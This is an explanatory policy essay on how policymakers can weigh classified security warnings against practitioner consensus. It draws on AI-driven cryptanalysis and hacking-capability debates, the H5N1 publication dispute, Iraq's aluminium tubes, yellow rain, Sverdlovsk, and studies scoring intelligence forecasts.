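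Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA already knew of the attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that it did, because the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 and kept the larger P-384. But the NSA had previously used P-256 for its less important secrets, and may have wanted a single higher standard for everything. Whitehouse called the discovery new, although he may not know everything the NSA knew. Wang's theory fits the known facts, but that does not make it likely, and it would be hard to refute without access to the agency's files.

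Secrecy can hide good news as well. The review panel asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. If a company had spent millions of dollars attacking RSA and found nothing, knowing that would help everyone who still depends on RSA. Valsorda took some comfort from the lattice papers because they suggested that the companies had examined the new standards and published the best attack they had found.

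Even less information may come out in future. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Reuters reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request, in Anthropic's case since October. According to Geo News' version of the story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

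Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the government was right to make these decisions because codebreaking was a "huge national security issue". Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI partly support him, since if two companies found something within months, a third will probably find it soon. A short delay could still help if defenders used it to replace the weak systems, but to do that efficiently, they need to be told which systems are weak.

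The next evidence may come from NIST, which has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. If NIST retires 256-bit curves well before RSA, Valsorda's reading will look much stronger.

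## Incentives and institutional habits on each side

People who can't see the evidence for a warning often judge it by what the speaker stands to gain. In December 2026 an outsider could suspect the NSA of wanting power over AI research, or suspect AI companies of advertising how clever their models were. Either suspicion could be correct and the warning could still be true. A motive matters most when the speaker would have given the warning whether or not it was true, because the warning is then very weak evidence.

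### How blame affects official warnings

Politicians and the public blame officials much more for a missed attack than for a false alarm. Suppose a missed attack would do 50 times as much damage to an official's career as a needless warning. If p is the probability of an attack, the official does better by warning whenever

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true for any probability above about 2%. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 5% will therefore warn. If that estimate is right, nothing will happen after 19 out of 20 such warnings. Practitioners will remember 19 false alarms, even though the official judged the probability correctly every time.

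This is only a problem if the official's incentive differs from the public interest. If a missed attack also does the public 50 times as much harm as a needless warning, the official is warning at the right probability. If it does only 10 times as much, the official should wait until the probability of an attack reaches about 9%. Officials also don't bear all the harm of a false alarm, because it may lead people to ignore the next warning, which may come from somebody else.

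Blame can change what officials say without changing what they believe. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied beliefs by asking 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

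The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement put to them was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. Friedman suggests that this habit may contribute to threat inflation. It would make an official too ready to agree that hackers will use AI to shut down a bank, or that the bank's defences will hold, depending on which one a minister asks about.

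Friedman did not test practitioners, so these results don't show that officials are worse judges. A group of 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys and were about as overconfident as the officials. The surveys also measured quick intuitions rather than finished assessments. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in their normal work, which found them underconfident. Overconfidence may also be fairly easy to reduce, since officials did better after two minutes of reading about earlier participants' mistakes.

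A threat can also bring an agency money and authority. The rules the NSA was considering in December would let it see AI companies' most significant codebreaking results first. That would make the agency more powerful, but an agency with nothing to gain might propose the same rules if it thought the results were dangerous.

Agencies may also play down dangers to avoid a panic or to keep using a technique that a warning would reveal. The secrecy around DES, for example, protected a method of attacking other ciphers. If an agency both breaks into computers and defends them, its silence about a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is harmless.

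### What practitioners stand to gain or lose

By 2026 many people in computing were tired of exaggerated claims about AI. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, collected security researchers' reactions to Mythos. He also quoted the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared AI launches to yearly iPhone launches, except that "the product is existential dread". Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say until they can verify it independently.

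That rule is sensible, but discounting a claim gives you no reason to believe the opposite. Newport went further and suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. He called a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on one hacking benchmark solid incremental progress, but it also means that the failure rate roughly halved. Sceptics should check evidence that suits them as carefully as they check a company's press release. Newport cited two reports that small models could match Mythos's discoveries, but a reader replied that both described the same experiment, by the security firm Aisle, which has a competing product.

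The virologists who forecast the results of the laboratory trial underestimated how difficult the skills were to learn, although pride in a hard-won skill could lead experts to exaggerate the difficulty. Fear of new rules is a more concrete motive than pride. A biologist who has to wait months for permission for an experiment loses time and perhaps funding, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people.

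But many practitioners gain from alarm. Security firms sell protection, and biosecurity researchers can win grants to study threats. This makes the calm reaction to Mythos more persuasive in one respect, because several of the people who expressed it to Reuters worked for security firms that could have used the fear to sell their products. A suspicious reader could find motives for the calm too. Semgrep, which Isaac Evans runs, sells software that scans code for flaws, so a model that does this well could become a competitor. Cynthia Kaiser stressed that ransomware gangs were succeeding without AI, and her firm, Halcyon, sells protection against ransomware. Motives are so easy to find for either view that they give little indication of which is right.

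Olvera thinks incentives push the public debate in biology towards alarm. The people who best understand the risks mostly work in laboratories, government agencies or national security, and seldom write about them publicly. Advocacy and policy organisations fill the gap, and they have incentives to focus on the worst cases. If Olvera is right, a policymaker who reads only published work will overestimate how worried the specialists are. This is uncertain, because some silent specialists may be more worried than the advocates.

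### Warnings from AI companies

An AI company that warns about its own model may lose sales and attract regulation, but it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. According to Reuters, Anthropic's presentation of Mythos and its decision to invite selected firms to test their defences helped raise both the company's stature and the perceived threat. Despite that stature, the Pentagon still treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

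A company loses little by talking about danger, but it usually loses more by keeping a finished product off the market, because competitors can take its customers. Anthropic may have given up less by withholding Mythos, since Reuters noted that the model's demands for computing power already limited who could use it. Keeping the model private also made Anthropic's claims harder to check, which is why the British government's tests that April were so useful.

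The incentive reverses when a company is about to release a model, because evidence of danger could delay the launch. Its reassurances about a model it is selling therefore need at least as much outside checking as its warnings about one it has held back.

### The certainty trough

People's confidence in a technology also depends on how close they are to it. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the most confident people are committed users one step away from the technology, rather than those who know it best. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, had developed the idea in a 1990 book about the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions went into them. Committed users, such as officials who managed the missile programme, saw the figures without the difficulties and were the most confident. Distant critics,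 including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, were the most doubtful. The trough is the dip for committed users on a graph of uncertainty against distance, where the line starts high for the engineers and ends even higher for the critics.

Harry Collins, another sociologist, says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that in science "distance lends enchantment", because results look more decisive to people who are further from the work.

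Some reactions to AI testing fit the certainty trough. Britain's AI Security Institute listed what its simulated networks left out. A minister who heard only that a model had taken over a company network would probably be more certain of the danger than the testers were. Critics who distrusted the whole industry doubted that the results meant much.

Anthropic's researchers fit MacKenzie's graph less well. They built Mythos, so they should have been in the doubtful group on the near side of the trough, but they were among the most alarmed. One explanation is that they had direct knowledge of only part of the evidence. They knew how the model behaved, but a hospital's security staff knew more about whether an attack would work there, and an intelligence agency knew more about who might try one. A developer can be cautious enough about a test score and still be too confident about what criminals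 will do with the model. The graph therefore works better for a single claim, such as a test score, than for the overall risk.

Myanna Lahsen raised a similar objection after interviewing and observing climate modellers. Several groups contribute to a climate model, and its producers and users are hard to separate. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' flaws. The same can happen with AI. Daniel Stenberg did not build Mythos, but he knew curl well enough to recognise that most of the flaws Mythos reported in it were not real.

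Collins describes another difficulty, which he calls the experimenter's regress. When a scientist fails to reproduce a result, the failure counts against the result only if the scientist did the experiment properly. Experimental skill is partly tacit, so people can argue indefinitely about whether the scientist had enough of it. Similarly, when a model fails a hacking test, either the model lacks the ability or the testers did not know how to bring it out. In Booz Allen's test, for example, a better harness let a much weaker model rival Mythos. A practitioner may find a failed test reassuring, while an official may wonder what a more skilled tester would have found.

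Secrecy can also keep the best-informed doubts out of public debate. In *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, an interview by Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), MacKenzie recalls that the people he met in the nuclear weapons complex faced harsh criminal penalties for revealing secrets. If the people who produce a classified assessment can't discuss its flaws, the public hears mainly from officials who rely on it and critics who have never seen it.

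### Publication, secrecy and proof

Practitioners learn to believe what somebody has demonstrated. A security researcher proves that a flaw matters by writing an exploit, and a biologist publishes methods so that other laboratories can repeat the work. Requiring a demonstration catches many mistakes, but it is a poor way to decide whether to protect a hospital, because the most convincing demonstration of the risk would be an actual attack.

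Officials more often plan for the worst case they consider plausible and ask what would stop it. They can act before anyone gets hurt, but they may struggle to find evidence that would let them drop a plan, since no experiment can prove that an attack will never happen. They also share secrets on a need-to-know basis, which limits the damage from a leak but leaves fewer people to notice an error.

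In 2011 and 2012, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, had to decide whether journals should publish two papers about bird flu. Most of its members were scientists, and the board showed both sets of habits.

### The bird-flu papers

Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed about 59% of the people known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams.

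In December 2011 the NIH announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013), a collection of official statements, includes the board's explanation. Its members unanimously supported the advice because they judged the potential harm to be unusually large and greater than the benefit of full publication. They acknowledged that such advice was unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the board had considered giving similar advice about the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus but decided against it, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

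Many virologists objected, though others supported the board. Peter Palese, a prominent flu researcher, argued that the fatality rate was misleading because mild infections went uncounted. Zimmer's *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill* quotes a statement from the editors of *Science*, which was considering Fouchier's paper, that the knowledge could be essential for developing treatments faster. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to suspend some of their H5N1 experiments for 60 days. This delayed their own research, which is hard to explain if they cared only about avoiding restrictions.

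The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Both teams had revised their papers, and members also received unpublished data about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's, they voted 12 to 6 for publication. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

| | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
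|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, because the altered virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it appeared to be both |
| Would the data help public health? | Possibly, by improving surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, and they might distract from more important natural mutations |
| What about other countries? | Withholding the data could damage cooperation against pandemics | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of sharing would take time |

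The majority approved the paper on the conditions that Fouchier make several scientific clarifications and add no information that would let someone make a virus with both dangerous properties. The NSABB's shorter public statement (2012) left these conditions out, so a reader could have thought that the majority approved the paper as it stood.

The first row of the table shows a disagreement about fact. Eighteen people read the same paper, questioned its author and attended the same meeting, and still disagreed about how dangerous the altered virus was. Access to secret information did not produce agreement, although it may have narrowed the disagreement in ways outsiders can't see.

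It is also hard to say why so many members changed their advice. Kawaoka thought they now better understood the public health benefits, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The NIH said the board had considered "relevant security information", in a passage reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). But the majority's published reasons concerned the papers, surveillance and cooperation, and included no finding from the classified briefing.

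The board's options had also changed. Its December advice depended on finding a way to give the full details to researchers and health officials who legitimately needed them. Later discussions led to the conclusion that nobody could set up such a system quickly, if at all. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had in effect removed the option of a partial version, so members had to choose between full publication and none. A member who still preferred a partial version could have voted to publish because suppressing the whole paper seemed worse. We therefore can't infer from the votes how far members' estimates of the danger had fallen.

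Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained to the NIH in a letter that later leaked. He believed officials had designed the agenda to produce the outcome that occurred, although he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. He wrote that the experts who advised the board did similar research, so its decision would affect their own laboratories. He also called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard, because it left out irresponsible researchers who might repeat the work without proper precautions, and extremists who might release a virus among pigs. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter in detail, though Osterholm's own research centre publishes the news service. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publication, said his points were valid and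 deserved serious discussion.

Amy Patterson of the NIH rejected the charges, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and sent no comments. She also wrote that the board's members were impartial experts and that Osterholm had presented some of the views he said were missing. She could not discuss the briefing's contents, but said many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

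Patterson's reply about the agenda is fairly strong, but her reply about the briefing is weaker, because Osterholm had named particular gaps and secrecy prevented her from saying whether he was right. The visiting experts had a stake in the result, but they also knew the work better than almost anyone. Osterholm proposed also bringing in disinterested specialists, which would have let the board test the experts' claims without losing their knowledge.

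In this case the scientists on the board raised the alarm first, and officials had a reason to want a calmer verdict, because the NIH had funded the research and publication would end an awkward dispute. On 20 April the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and the NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's new advice, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

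The board had also urged the government to develop a secure way of sharing dangerous findings with people who needed them. AI companies can do something like this more easily than scientific journals can, because they can let approved users run a model on their own servers without giving them a copy. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which let it avoid the choice the board had faced between full release and none. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this option for that model.

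## Earlier disputes and who proved right

It is still hard to tell whether the vote on the bird-flu papers was right, because a lack of attacks wouldn't prove that publishing was safe. Some older disputes between specialists and governments have clearer answers. In the best-known ones, all about weapons, someone eventually obtained evidence that one side had lacked or ignored.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

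In March 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Authorities overseas seized a shipment, so analysts had samples to examine. The tubes were 81 millimetres across, the right size for the bodies of small battlefield rockets. They could also be modified to make rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form that a bomb needs. The CIA judged that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which employs the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought rockets were more likely.

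The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 report of a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, sets out Energy's reasons. The tubes were too narrow for a good centrifuge and their walls were too thick. A centrifuge made from them would have been a fifth to a quarter as effective as a prototype Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War, and making enough uranium for one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 of them. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as rocket parts that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

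After the 2003 invasion, the team that searched for Iraq's weapons concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were for rockets. It found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Oddly, Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting rougher ones made at home. The team put this down to bureaucracy and fear, since engineers had tightened the specifications partly to avoid blame for faulty rockets.

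Specialists disagreed about the tubes. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons judged them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had circulated them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. According to an account in National Review, the CIA also consulted people from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges, and they agreed with the agency. But the commission describes work at the same laboratory that found the tubes could enrich uranium, though not well.

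A policymaker would have learned more by asking what each group had checked than by counting experts, which might have suggested a draw. The Energy Department had compared the tubes with Iraq's rockets, and the Army's analysts had not.

Policymakers did hear about the disagreement. But when the CIA mentioned it, it added that everyone agreed the tubes *could* work in centrifuges. That was true, but the Energy Department was arguing about what Iraq was likely to do with them.

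In October 2002 the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, with the tubes as the main evidence. Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded their dissent about the tubes. Yet Energy accepted the overall conclusion, so a reader who looked only at that conclusion would have found the nuclear specialists agreeing with the CIA. The department relied on weaker signs, such as attempts to buy magnets and a report, later found to rest on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. An Energy analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

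Only the State Department's bureau rejected that conclusion. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the bureau contributed little new thinking on the tubes and sensibly deferred to Energy, but it recognised that there was not much of a case without the tubes. Energy's specialists were right about the technical question but wrong about the larger one, where their knowledge of centrifuges helped them less.

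Analysts who favoured the centrifuge theory also explained away evidence against it. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said so whether or not it was true, yet some analysts counted the statement as support for their theory. The commission traced this habit to the aftermath of the Gulf War, when the agencies discovered they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and became determined not to be fooled again. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

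The dissent had even less influence on the public case for war. President George W. Bush and senior officials widely described the tubes as key centrifuge components, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2003) recounts. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made them central to his argument at the United Nations that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. International inspectors had already told him they disagreed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*. A Senate committee's 2004 report concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* describes.

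Specialist skill settled this case, along with physical evidence that both sides could examine. Secret reporting had revealed the purchase but did little to explain its purpose, so the officials who were wrong had no hidden proof that would have persuaded the doubters.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that his government had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia, and it blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill. An American university laboratory had reported trichothecenes, which are poisons made by fungi, in a few samples.

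Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, examined the yellow spots with colleagues, including specialists in pollen and bees. The spots were mostly pollen, and the grains were hollow, as if digested. The team concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers and defecate in flight. In 1984 some of the team went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of droppings. The bees fly high enough that people below may see only the yellow drops.

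US officials had suggested that the attackers mixed pollen with the toxin to make it easier to inhale. That could explain the pollen, but not why bees had already digested it. British and US Army laboratories later tested many more samples and could not confirm that they contained the toxins.

Physical evidence again did most to settle the argument about the spots, but it took specialists from outside the weapons field to identify them, because a chemist looking for poison had little reason to know how Asian honeybees behave.

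The evidence that the yellow spots were harmless bee droppings is strong, but the evidence about what happened in each village is much weaker. Disease, hunger or ordinary weapons could account for many of the reported illnesses and deaths, and some people may have been exposed to a different chemical that left no usable sample. Some survivors and researchers still believe that toxin attacks took place, and the US government has never formally withdrawn the accusation.

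### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

Meselson was also on the wrong side of a dispute about anthrax for years. In the spring of 1979, an outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed nearly 70 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

After newspapers reported the outbreak, American intelligence analysts looked again at secret satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. This evidence fitted an accident well, but it couldn't show how the victims had caught anthrax.

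Meselson found the Soviet account plausible for much of the 1980s. Anthrax does spread through infected meat, and he could not yet visit the city to question the victims' families. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team there. That same year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak.

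Local doctors had kept autopsy material, and some documents had escaped confiscation. The team also interviewed relatives to find out where the victims had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported that most victims had been in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Animals had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. Meselson called the findings "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, blamed a faulty filter, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome Autopsy Specimens*.

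Secret reporting had pointed to the right answer more than a decade earlier, but access to the city and the autopsy material settled the question. Meselson had much the same expertise in both disputes, but he could examine the yellow rain spots in his laboratory, whereas for years his view of Sverdlovsk depended heavily on what Soviet officials chose to disclose. The evidence he could examine was therefore a better guide to whether he was right than his reputation was.

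### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

These three disputes are too few to establish how often specialists are right. If Iraq and yellow rain count as wins for the specialists and Sverdlovsk as a win for the officials, the specialists were right two-thirds of the time. Even if the disputes had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

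The earlier disputes that have been written about are not a random sample, because people write more about failures than about routine successes. Suppose intelligence agencies and outside specialists disagree 1,000 times and the agencies are right in 800 cases. If historians write about 10% of the agencies' mistakes and 1% of their successes, readers will hear of 20 mistakes and 8 successes. The agencies will appear to have been wrong 71% of the time, when they were wrong 20% of the time.

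It is also unclear which side should get credit for each win. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists were government employees with security clearances, and the Army's rocket experts were specialists too. Adding DES, whose secret changes made it stronger, and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose critics had good reason to suspect a trapdoor, would not make the list more representative.

### Scoring ordinary intelligence forecasts

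Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring every suitable forecast in a set of reports, including the dull ones. Mandel and Barnes did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) for a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. From 2005 to 2011, the unit's 15 analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to many forecasts in their internal drafts. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit later judged whether the predicted events had happened.

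The analysts put 94% of the 1,514 forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.074. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The analysts' main fault was caution. Changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with similar changes to the low probabilities, would have cut the typical gap between their forecasts and the real frequencies from about 13 percentage points to 5. They were more cautious about questions that mattered more to policymakers. This caution can exaggerate an unlikely danger, because an analyst who should say almost 0% says 10% instead.

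The questions may have been fairly easy, since a forecast that no war will start in the next six months is usually right. Nobody outside the unit answered the same questions, so it is hard to tell how much skill they required. But the analysts also did well on the forecasts the experts rated as harder. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out forecasts with unclear outcomes and forecasts without numbers, which could have skewed the results. When they added each group back using rough assumptions, the average score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097.

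A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". The forecasts were again accurate but too cautious. The analysts did as well on their reports' most important judgments as on the rest, which counts against the idea that easy topics explain the results.

The officials surveyed for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* averaged a Brier score of 0.280, compared with 0.074 for the Canadian analysts (lower is better). The two groups answered different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The officials also answered quickly and alone, while managers reviewed the Canadian forecasts and colleagues often commented on them. That review may explain part of the difference, so policymakers have some reason to trust a finished assessment more than an official's remark in a meeting.

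The same article cites a less flattering study, by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, of 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports. They compared the reports with a prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet points on whether events would happen and the prices served as probabilities. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, these estimates were 42 percentage points away from the outcome, compared with 30 for the market. Both methods predicted more events than happened. For example, the five analysts thought the reports gave 24 events a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, but only 8 of them happened.

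David Mandel later reanalysed the data and doubted that the market had been more accurate than the reports. The five readers had written down their own forecasts before reading each report, and their estimates of what the report meant tended to follow those forecasts. Those forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's. So the study may have measured how well people turn vague prose into numbers as much as how accurate the reports' forecasts were.

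The vagueness was itself a problem. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, readers' estimates of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points, so two ministers could reach opposite conclusions about what the agency believed.

### Nuclear forecasts

Neither the Canadian nor the American study tested intelligence analysts against outside specialists on a technical threat, but the history of nuclear forecasting allows a rough comparison. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed attempts since the start of the Cold War to predict which countries would get nuclear weapons and when. Most forecasters expected the weapons to spread faster than they did, but intelligence agencies were less pessimistic than independent experts and therefore more accurate.

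Intelligence agencies also improved. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures. Analysts of Iraq had also tried to learn from failure, but they had only one big surprise to draw on and overcorrected.

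A scholar writing for Good Authority calculated that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. High scores may be partly because most countries never try to build a bomb, so an analyst can usually be right by assuming that a country isn't trying.

Specialists have an advantage on some forecasting questions but not others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In the 2025 laboratory trial, superforecasters came closer than virologists to predicting how many novices would succeed. A specialist's record on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on another,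 even within the same field.

Some intelligence analysts object to scoring forecasts at all. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, quotes analysts who argue that if they wait until they are confident, policymakers will have no time to prepare. But early warnings can have probabilities too. If an agency gives each of 50 separate warnings a 10% chance, about five should come true, and the agency can check whether they did. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most agencies don't keep track of this, so they don't know how accurate they are or whether they tend to warn too much or too little.

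## How policymakers can weigh practitioner consensus against classified assessments

When a security agency is worried and practitioners are calm, a minister can't follow whichever side has been right more often, because few forecasts from either have been scored. The minister can instead split the question into parts, work out what the secret evidence would have to be to explain the disagreement, correct for the appeal of secrecy, show the evidence to practitioners with security clearances, record everyone's forecasts, and look for actions that make sense whoever is right.

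### Split the question

No single group can fully answer how dangerous a model is. Practitioners know most about feasibility, such as whether a model can write a working exploit, while officials know most about intent and targets, such as which foreign units are trying to get into power companies. Neither group has special authority on how much risk to accept. That decision belongs to elected politicians, because the public suffers the harm from an attack and pays for the precautions.

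Engineers have long divided risks in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues describe a 1975 study of nuclear reactors that broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. They warn that this method works less well for AI, because it assumes people can list most of the ways a system might fail.

Expertise also has gaps. The virologists who forecast the laboratory trial understood the procedures but misjudged how many novices would complete them. Policymakers can therefore ask each group which of its claims come from its own work. For example, an official who says a model could take over a bank is relying on somebody else's tests, and a software engineer who says criminals won't bother to try is guessing about their intent.

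### Ask what the secret evidence would have to be

Many policymakers, including most legislators and allied governments, hear that an agency is worried but never see why. They can still treat the warning as evidence, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a minister starts with a 5% probability that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. If officials would warn 90% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 3, and a warning raises the odds to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. If they would warn only 5% of the time when it isn't real, the ratio would be 18, and a warning would raise the probability to about 49%.

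The officials are equally good at spotting real dangers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from their false alarms. A policymaker should therefore try to find out how often the agency has warned about things that never happened. If nobody has kept a record, the policymaker can at least ask what consequences the officials faced for giving the warning, since fear of being blamed for missing a danger leads officials to warn even when the danger is unlikely.

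Policymakers can also use Bayes' rule to work out how strong the classified evidence must be to explain a disagreement. Suppose a practitioner puts the danger at 5%, and an official who has read the classified file puts it at 50%. If they would have agreed without the file, its contents must be 19 times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. A minister can ask the official which evidence in the file is that strong. An intercepted order to attack a particular bank might be. A report that a foreign unit has obtained the model probably isn't, because such a unit would want to try any leading model, whether or not it was dangerous. Similarly, the aluminum tubes that Iraq bought were weak evidence of a nuclear weapons program because Iraq also needed them for rockets.

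If nothing in the classified file is strong enough to explain the disagreement, the official must have started with a higher estimate of the risk than the practitioner. They can then argue about base rates, which usually doesn't require classified information.

A consensus of practitioners is evidence too, but its strength depends on whether their information comes from separate sources. Suppose a researcher would call a danger overblown 80% of the time if it were small and 40% of the time if it were serious. One such verdict halves the odds that the danger is serious. Ten independent verdicts would divide the odds by about 1,000. But if all ten researchers are relying on the same test, their verdicts together only halve the odds. The same is true of officials, since five allied agencies may sign a warning that comes from one agency's report.

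These calculations depend on guesses, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. Trying a range of false-alarm rates to see whether the decision changes is safer than trusting a single estimate.

### Correct for the appeal of secrecy

People may give a secret document too much weight just because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments on foreign policy.

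In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser deciding whether to support four foreign politicians. They received one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. Some were told the unfavourable facts were secret, and others were told the favourable ones were. *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article about the research, reports that support averaged 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the unfavourable facts were labelled secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were.

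The second experiment gave 56 students two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft. The papers took different sides, according to a passage by the psychologists that Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. Only one paper had a stamp showing that it used to be secret. Students rated the National Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality when it had the stamp and 6.89 when it didn't.

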